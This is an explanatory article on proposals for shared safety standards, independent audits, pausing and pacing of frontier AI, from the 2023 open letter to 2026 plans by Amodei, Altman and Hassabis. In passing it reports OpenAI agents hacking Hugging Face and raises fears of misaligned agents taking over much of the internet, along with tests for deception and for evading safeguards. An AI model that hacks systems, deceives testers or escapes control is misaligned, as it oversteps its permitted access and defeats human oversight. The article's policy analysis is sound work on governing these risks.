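# Shared safety standards and independent audits for advanced AI, as an alternative to halting development

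## The 2023 open letter and what it asked for

Shared safety standards for advanced AI are written rules that several companies agree, or are legally required, to follow when building, testing, securing and releasing the most capable AI systems. In an independent audit, outsiders check whether a company follows these rules. Some people have proposed working on standards and audits during a halt to AI development, and others have proposed them instead of a halt. The best-known early version of the proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable language model open to the public.

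More than 31,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and that the other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. The exact wording is therefore much stronger evidence of what the institute wanted than of what the signatories wanted.

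### The text of the letter

In the letter, the institute asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked companies and independent experts to use that time to write and adopt "a set of shared safety protocols" for AI design and development, which outside experts would audit and oversee. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

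The letter called for a pause only in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Training is the stage at which a model learns from data, over weeks or months of computation. Companies could keep selling and improving their existing models, and other AI research could continue. The institute said the request applied to very few companies.

Kahn noted in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100* (2023) that the institute had not defined "more powerful". Two days after that article, the institute suggested in its FAQ that training compute, the total amount of calculation used in a training run, could serve as the measure. A pause could then apply to every run above some threshold. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so the reference point for the threshold was an outside estimate. The pause was also meant to be public and verifiable and to include "all key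 actors", but Kahn pointed out that the letter contained no method of verification.

The letter called for AI companies and independent experts to write the safety protocols together. It didn't specify who would choose the experts or what would happen if they and the companies disagreed. It gave governments no part in drafting the protocols, but in the next paragraph the institute asked developers to work with policymakers "in parallel" on new regulators, liability law and a certification system.

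Under the letter, "independent outside experts" would do the auditing, but the institute did not name them. The letter has no rule against the same people helping to write the protocols and then auditing them, and it does not specify who would pay them. Grammatically, the experts audit the protocols, though the natural reading is that they audit whether companies comply. Because the protocols would cover design and development, auditors would have to look at work inside the company long before there was a product to test.

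The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if companies refused to pause. This fallback applied only to the pause. If the companies had stopped for six months and then agreed on weak rules or none at all, they could have resumed training under the letter's terms.

Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute described its request differently in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments. The pause was now to last until companies had protocols in place that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. This is a much larger demand than the letter's pause, which would end on a set date, because nobody knew how long it would take to write protocols that met that test. The longer pause does fit well with the sentence the institute printed in bold in the letter, which would allow powerful AI systems only once there is confidence that their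 effects will be positive and their risks manageable.

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where it is how sure a jury must be before it convicts. In a footnote, the institute claimed "ample legal precedent" for using the phrase here, and gave one example, the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles require that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". This is a weaker requirement, and it limits how much risk a system may carry, whereas the letter's phrase concerns how certain the assessor must be. A system can meet the OECD requirement while carrying some risk that people judge acceptable. The footnote therefore does not support the letter's standard, and the letter includes no way to measure compliance with it.

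### What the protocols were meant to contain

The letter has very little on this. The institute wanted research to make existing systems more "accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal", but the letter gave no tests for these qualities. The FAQ adds only the hope that companies would use the pause to coordinate on how to proceed more safely.

*Policymaking in the Pause* first recommends that the law require an accredited outside auditor to certify a high-risk system before a company deploys it. The requirement would cover models that are general-purpose, took large amounts of compute to train, or are likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Auditors would run each system through a range of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with scores. These would test whether people could turn the system into a weapon and whether it behaves unethically.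 The paper cites MACHIAVELLI, which scores power-seeking and ethical violations, as an example, but sets no pass marks.

A developer would earn the certificate by showing that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, had disclosed any remaining risks "deemed tolerable", and had procedures for limiting the harm from them. The institute was therefore prepared to certify systems with some known risk, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the letter's phrase. The institute took this approach from the "conformity assessments" in the European Union's draft AI Act, and contrasted it with the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, under which an organisation may "accept" the risks it creates for others.

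Certification before deployment would come too late for a danger that arises during training, so the institute's second recommendation covers access to large amounts of computing power. Governments would require a full risk assessment and a detailed plan for reducing the risks before granting access. To enforce this, they would monitor data centres, and software built into AI chips would alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. The other recommendations are national AI agencies with enforcement powers, strict liability for developers (who would pay for harm even without proof of negligence), measures against model leaks, public funding for safety research, and labels for AI-generated content.

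The institute had thus specified who should enforce the rules in far more detail than the rules themselves. It had also shifted responsibility for making them binding from the companies to the state. It conceded in both the FAQ and the paper that six months would probably not be enough, but argued that a pause would hold "the moving target still" while policymakers got started and would help build the political will for the rest of the work.

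### Six terms and a tall building

The letter and the debate that followed depend on six terms that people often confuse. It may help to compare AI development to a residential tower where tenants live on the finished floors while the builder keeps adding new ones on top. In the right-hand column, "developer" means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which the industry calls frontier models.

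| Term | At the tower | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The building code | A written rule on building, testing, securing or releasing AI that several developers agree to follow or must follow |
| Evaluation | A load test on a beam | A test of what a model can do or tends to do |
| Audit | An inspector with keys to the site and access to the builder's records compares both with the code | An outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a standard, using information that is not public |
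| Pause | No new floors for six months, or until the code is ready | A temporary stop to training models above some level, for a set time or until a set condition holds |
| Pacing | One new floor a month where there used to be one a week, so that the inspector can keep up | Slower growth in AI capabilities, without a stop, so that safety work can keep up |
| Halt | No new floors unless someone shows that a taller tower will stand | An open-ended stop that ends only if someone can show that going on is safe |

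The 2023 open letter would have left existing models in use. An evaluation covers much less than an audit. A developer can run an evaluation alone and choose what to test. An auditor may ask how the developer made that choice and what happened to anything that failed.

If nobody can prove that advanced AI is safe, development resumes by default after a six-month pause but stays stopped under a halt. A pause that lasts until some condition is met can end up close to a halt if the condition is very hard to meet, so the institute's rewording in April 2023 mattered.

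The word "pacing" has become common only recently, but the idea is already in the letter, in a passage the institute quoted from OpenAI. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their compute. The institute replied, "That point is now."

### Stopping and setting rules

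The institute presented the stop and the audited rules as one plan, but each can exist without the other. That makes four possible arrangements.

The letter proposed both a pause and shared safety standards. In its FAQ, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. Recombinant DNA is made by joining genetic material from different organisms, and scientists had halted their experiments with it over possible hazards. At the conference, researchers and government experts banned some experiments and allowed the rest to proceed under rules they designed.

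In its September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the institute asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. The prohibition is a halt by the definitions above. The statement includes conditions for lifting it, but no protocols or audits for companies in the meantime.

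The European Union regulates advanced AI without halting its development. Its AI Act, as Kumar and Manning describe in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), places extra requirements on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train. Companies may exceed that threshold whenever they like. The United States had, roughly speaking, neither a halt nor rules in 2023. "Anyone can do anything they want," the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, complained that September in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*.

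In the same interview, Tegmark said he expected AI safety standards to "cause there to be a pause", which complicates this division. He compared them to drug regulation, under which a company cannot sell a medicine until it has convinced regulators that the medicine is safe enough, however long that takes. If he is right, a standard could stop any company that fails to meet it, without a separate ban. But the standard would have to be strict, and it would have to apply before training as well as before sale, because a company tested only at release could keep training stronger models for its own use.

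Many signatories seem to have cared more about the rules than about the pause. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some did not think it was the right step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. None would have left AI entirely to the free market, though they differed widely on how strict regulation should be. The sample is small and self-selected, so it cannot show what all 31,000 signatories thought. But Tegmark also told Albergotti that an immediate pause was never the expectation.

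### What followed

No company paused. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times the likely figure for GPT-4, was Grok-3 in February 2025, from Musk's own company xAI. In the summer of 2023, leading companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House, which Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, called "not nearly up to the task" in Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023). Binding rules came more slowly. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) listed a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act, but still judged the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned". In 2026, more than 1,200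 AI company employees revived the idea of slowing down by asking the US government to help build the means to pace development, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The idea of outside audits also returned that September, in a voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

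There are now four competing views. Some people want AI capabilities to grow more slowly while companies and governments write the rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took this position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Others would let development continue as long as outsiders test the models. Supporters of a halt think that no audit can replace it, because nobody yet knows how to show that a system far more capable than its makers is safe. Others, including Trump, want the companies to regulate themselves.

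Their disagreements concern questions the 2023 letter left open. These include what the shared rules would have to contain, how much an auditor can find out about a system that its own developers do not fully understand, and whether the auditor can stay independent of the company that lets it in. They also disagree about how to bind a company that does not want to comply, and whether its rivals, at home and in other countries, would accept the same rules. The answer to the letter's original question, whether development has to stop while people write the rules, depends largely on these issues.

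## The case for slowing down while the rules are written

People who want AI companies to slow down while the rules are written argue that AI capabilities are growing faster than the methods for keeping AI safe, and that competition stops any one company from waiting for those methods to catch up. They say that slowing down together would give the companies more time, but that this would help only if they spent it on safety. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies competing for the lead in AI, made similar arguments.

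The claim about capabilities is based on how these companies now do research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were producing more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Recursive self-improvement is researchers' term for AI systems helping to build better ones, which then help to build the next.

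AI can speed up safety research too, which seems to weaken the case for slowing down. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that this research would still take time, even if AI did nearly all of it. Developers have to make sure at each stage that the next generation of AI will be safe, and a shorter development cycle leaves less time for each round of checks.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing.

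Competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. It probably also works better for safety tests, which rivals can easily copy, than for delays, which they have much less reason to copy.

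### The staff letter

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the letter's main passage in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warned that capabilities might soon grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to deliberately slow the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an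 international effort to develop such tools.

The employees wanted a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow it yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. This is a much smaller request than the one in the 2023 open letter, and people who disagreed about whether to slow down could sign it. By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the programmer akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, but wrote only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

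### Amodei's change of mind

By September, Amodei wanted more than the option to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly.

Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out cyberattacks, and were capable of little deception. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models sometimes misbehave in these ways, so researchers can investigate the causes and test remedies. Amodei believes an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. He would also use the time for longer testing, more careful day-to-day operations and interpretability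 (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

The argument that researchers need dangerous models to study is a good one for technical research, but the Future of Life Institute wanted the 2023 pause mainly for writing rules and arranging audits, which did not require such models. In 2026, Amodei was still asking companies to agree on common standards.

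Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is that in July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over much of the internet. In an earlier essay he had called it untenable to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. The September plan still faces that difficulty but leaves it until last, after measures that do not require China's agreement.

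The plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) says they would have desks, badges and company computers. They could speak to staff directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding just because it made the company look bad. Mowshowitz judges that the access companies have since granted falls short of this. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since a regulator's supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. Evaluators come first because companies can trust an agreement to slow down only if someone can check that the others are complying.

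Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei wanted the companies to start on voluntary standards at once, since legislation takes time. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China. These might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which he thought only barely possible. He compared it to the SALT treaties, which limited nuclear missiles during the Cold War.

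In the plan, Anthropic committed itself only to letting evaluators observe its work. Infobae objected that this would not slow development, and that every real slowdown in the plan depended on someone else. That was true in September, but in November Anthropic also delayed one of its own training runs.

### Five principles for a law

*Part 2*, which Amodei published on 30 November, is an outline for US legislation that would cover companies at or near the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) both summarise its principles, though neither thinks much of them:

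1. **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also test how well the company protects its models from theft. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release, and even its training or internal use.
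3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would require companies to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The government could block the training or use of a model above a given level of capability if safety and security had not improved to match.

These powers would reach much further into a company than those in a bill Anthropic was promoting in October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would also have to present its evidence to a federal judge.

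Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can mostly exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points but doubts that the first two principles would achieve much by themselves. The leading companies already test their models. A company could probably get around a required risk report if it wanted to, and much depends on who decides whether the report is good enough.

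### How the waiting period would work

Amodei does not think AI models can yet build their successors without human help, but he expects that they may soon. He sees danger in a loop in which each model shortens the time needed to build the next. The table uses invented numbers to show how a wait would affect such a loop. It assumes that the first successor takes 120 days to build, that each new model halves the time for the one after it, and that no work happens during the wait.

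| Successor | Finished without a wait | Finished with a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Day 120 | Day 180 |
| Second | Day 180 | Day 300 |
| Third | Day 210 | Day 390 |
| Fourth | Day 225 | Day 465 |

Without a wait, the gaps between generations keep shrinking, and the company could in theory get through any number of generations before day 240. A 60-day wait would keep every gap to at least 60 days, so the newest model could contribute to a successor at most about six times a year, or four times with a 90-day wait.

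The delay would be shorter than in the table, because staff and older models could keep working. The company could even finish another model during the wait, as long as the newest one was not used to build it. The rule therefore limits how quickly improvements can build on one another without capping the number of models a company trains.

La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it influences its successor, so they could deal with any unintended aims they found before the model passed them on. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In the 14-day version Anthropic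 is trying, staff may still use a new model for security and safety research once they have judged it safe to use internally.

That exception could be hard to police. Finding errors in training data, for example, can make the next model both safer and more capable. Nobody outside the company can see how its staff use an unreleased model, so the waiting period would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

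### OpenAI's evolving limit

On the day *Part 2* appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal would limit how far AI gets ahead of people, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how fast it improves. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be.

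Under the proposal, a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, the main issue would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

They would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Researchers calculate perplexity by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, then taking the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower is better.

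Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki has admitted that companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its models considerably more capable by other means. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure but wants the law to set the limits, whereas Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared between companies.

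### Pacing and the 2023 pause

Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, pacing lets training continue if developers meet certain conditions. These conditions have no end date and also cover what a company does with a finished model, which the pause would not have restricted. A single company can begin pacing by admitting evaluators, while the pause was supposed to include every major developer from the start.

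Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But his fifth principle could stop a company's training for as long as its safeguards fell short. If the government set the requirements high enough, that company would in practice be paused.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei's September call to slow down. Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules six days earlier. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also urged the companies to coordinate their pace, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

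Embedded evaluators have perhaps the firmest support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman promised OpenAI would admit them too. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Congressman Ted Lieu called them a good step but asked whether Anthropic could certify that it was able to turn its models off. President Trump rejected the slowdown itself, but even the accord he reached with AI companies in September recommends similar access, according to Amodei. The waiting period seems to have less support, since Altman and Brockman's proposal does not include one.

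### Whether the proposals serve the companies

Anthropic went public in November 2026, shortly before *Part 2* appeared. Some people had already dismissed the September essay as what Alberto called "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", though Alberto took Amodei's worries at face value. Hot Air went further and argued that the proposed rules would put Anthropic's rivals under auditors with financial and personal ties to Anthropic and its backers.

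Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, or seeking regulation that serves its own interests. He replies that it has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. When CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* asked him about an earlier charge of "safety theater", he said that people could already verify some of the company's claims and that others would depend on the future. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and that it publishes commercially sensitive perplexity figures. Anthropic warned investors before the listing that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026).

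Most of these replies rest on the companies' own accounts of what they gave up. *Part 2* came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares, which counts a little against the simplest form of the charge. The critics' best evidence may be Amodei's statement in the September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rule that slows every company equally keeps the leaders in front, which makes it easier for them to accept and also gives them a commercial reason to propose it.

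But parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic. The waiting period would most burden companies whose models contribute most to research, including Anthropic. The plan also asks Congress to allow stricter state laws and to leave companies open to lawsuits even when they have followed the rules, which a company mainly seeking protection would be unlikely to request.

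## The case for continuing development under outside testing

Three months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei argued that companies should keep developing AI as fast as they could but have outsiders test each frontier model before its release. A model that failed would stay off the market. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, proposed another version in July. Both men have since supported slowing down as well, and Hassabis's proposal already allowed for it as a last resort. But the tests also appeal to people who want no slowdown. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who generally opposes technology regulation, thought Hassabis's idea had merit.

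### Why test instead of pausing

A pause holds back every new model, including safe ones. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis predicts that AI will speed up drug discovery and clean energy development, with perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. If he is even roughly right, each month of delay postpones large benefits. His plan would delay a model that passed testing by about a month at most.

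Testing real models also shows which rules are worth having. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this several times with its own safety policy. This was one reason the company supported little more than disclosure rules in earlier years, when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Rules written during a pause, with no new models to test them on, could go wrong in the same way.

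According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, Altman considers accidents unavoidable with any new technology and hopes that open reporting of small ones will help companies avoid catastrophic ones. This approach works only if the early accidents are small enough to recover from.

A long pause in the United States alone could use up the American lead in AI and let other countries get ahead, whereas a month of tests would not. Foreign developers would also have to pass the same tests to sell in the American market. Amodei thinks a country with powerful AI could have an advantage over one three years behind it like that of Second World War marines over medieval swordsmen. The American lead is much shorter than three years. In July, Kahn described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

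Governments may also intervene even without written rules. In June 2026, a US government directive told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A regular test would at least let companies know beforehand what they had to pass.

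### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body that the federal government oversees and the AI industry mostly pays for. The body would need a lot of money, because large-scale testing takes expensive computing power and the best testers could earn high salaries at AI companies. He told Axios that independent members should hold most of the board's seats. They would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and would sit with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

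The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model, whatever country it came from. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. The body would encourage frontier developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, keep out hackers and fund enough safety research.

At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review "up to 30 days before release". This wording sets a maximum, so a company could submit a model much closer to release and still take part. Testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whether it deceived people and whether it tried to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

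Developers would have a say in the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model specifically to pass. It would revise the tests perhaps every three months and drop any that had become too easy.

Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis thinks this could happen quickly, but he does not set a deadline or say who would decide that the tests were good enough. Kahn quotes a response from Yoshua Bengio, who said he understood the practical argument for a voluntary system, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

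Bengio's point matters because the voluntary stage would add fairly little. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can already submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that the White House had not made public which models qualify or how the review works. Hassabis's body would presumably be more open about both, but a company could still refuse to take part.

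In a serious enough situation, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers. Hassabis does not define what would justify one.

### How far FINRA is a useful model

Hassabis based the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, licenses people who sell securities, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, and settles disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Members' fees fund this work. The law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the financial markets, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

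An AI body would start without that legal power. According to Kahn, the SEC is the only federal agency that the law explicitly authorizes to delegate powers to a self-regulator and oversee it. This may be why the White House considered putting the AI body under the SEC, even though the SEC's expertise is in securities. FINRA also has thousands of members, whereas the AI body would get most of its funding from a handful of companies, and losing any one of them would hurt its finances.

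Testing AI also carries security risks that examining a stockbroker's accounts does not. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that AI testers could easily discover things like instructions for a cyberweapon. The testers would also have early access to every leading company's models, which would make the testing body one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency.

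FINRA's record is not very encouraging. Its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one occasionally than to comply. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it could use the label to warn investors about high-risk brokers, though SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved it. Kahn reports both criticisms. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it has an interest in the matter, but it used public information that others can check.

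### Amodei's aviation model

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it and can ground aircraft already in service. The government would likewise be able to block a model's release or reverse it. Every model trained with more than a set amount of compute would have to undergo outside testing for four risks:

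- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three

The government could use its power only against these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Some people do not think such protections would be enough. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator controlled by the White House.

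A rule that applies only at release can miss the fourth risk, because the risk can arise from models that a company only uses internally. Amodei's November outline addressed this by extending the tests to training and internal use, but Hassabis's mandatory test would apply only at release. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so a check just before release would have come too late.

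Aviation also shows that a government agency with the power to refuse approval may still rely on the company's own staff to assess safety. The FAA had left much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

### The two designs compared

| | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|
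| Who writes the tests | The body, at first in consultation with developers | Not specified; a government agency or licensed private organisations would run them |
| Who can stop a release | Nobody at first; later the body, for the US market | The government, from the first day |
| Which models it covers | Those that score above benchmark thresholds | Those trained with more than a set amount of compute |
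| How soon it could start | Within months, as a voluntary scheme | After Congress passes a law |
| How quickly tests could change | Perhaps every three months | Depends on how much detail the law contains |

Hassabis hoped to have his testing body running by the end of 2026. Amodei's agency would be stronger from the start, but creating it could take a long time. President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Hassabis's tests would probably also need a law to become mandatory, so his design is faster mainly while compliance is voluntary.

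Other designs fall between these two or go beyond them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that a regulator set the standards after hearing from industry and independent researchers, and that it never lower them. The government could intervene in an emergency that the standards did not cover, but a court would promptly review its decision. Altman has suggested a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries as well as companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

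### The companies' talks

Hassabis's essay led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss a joint standards body, and for a time the White House seemed likely to support one. In July, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The White House drafted an executive order but dropped the effort after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

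The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the three companies were planning to form the group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had not announced a launch by early December.

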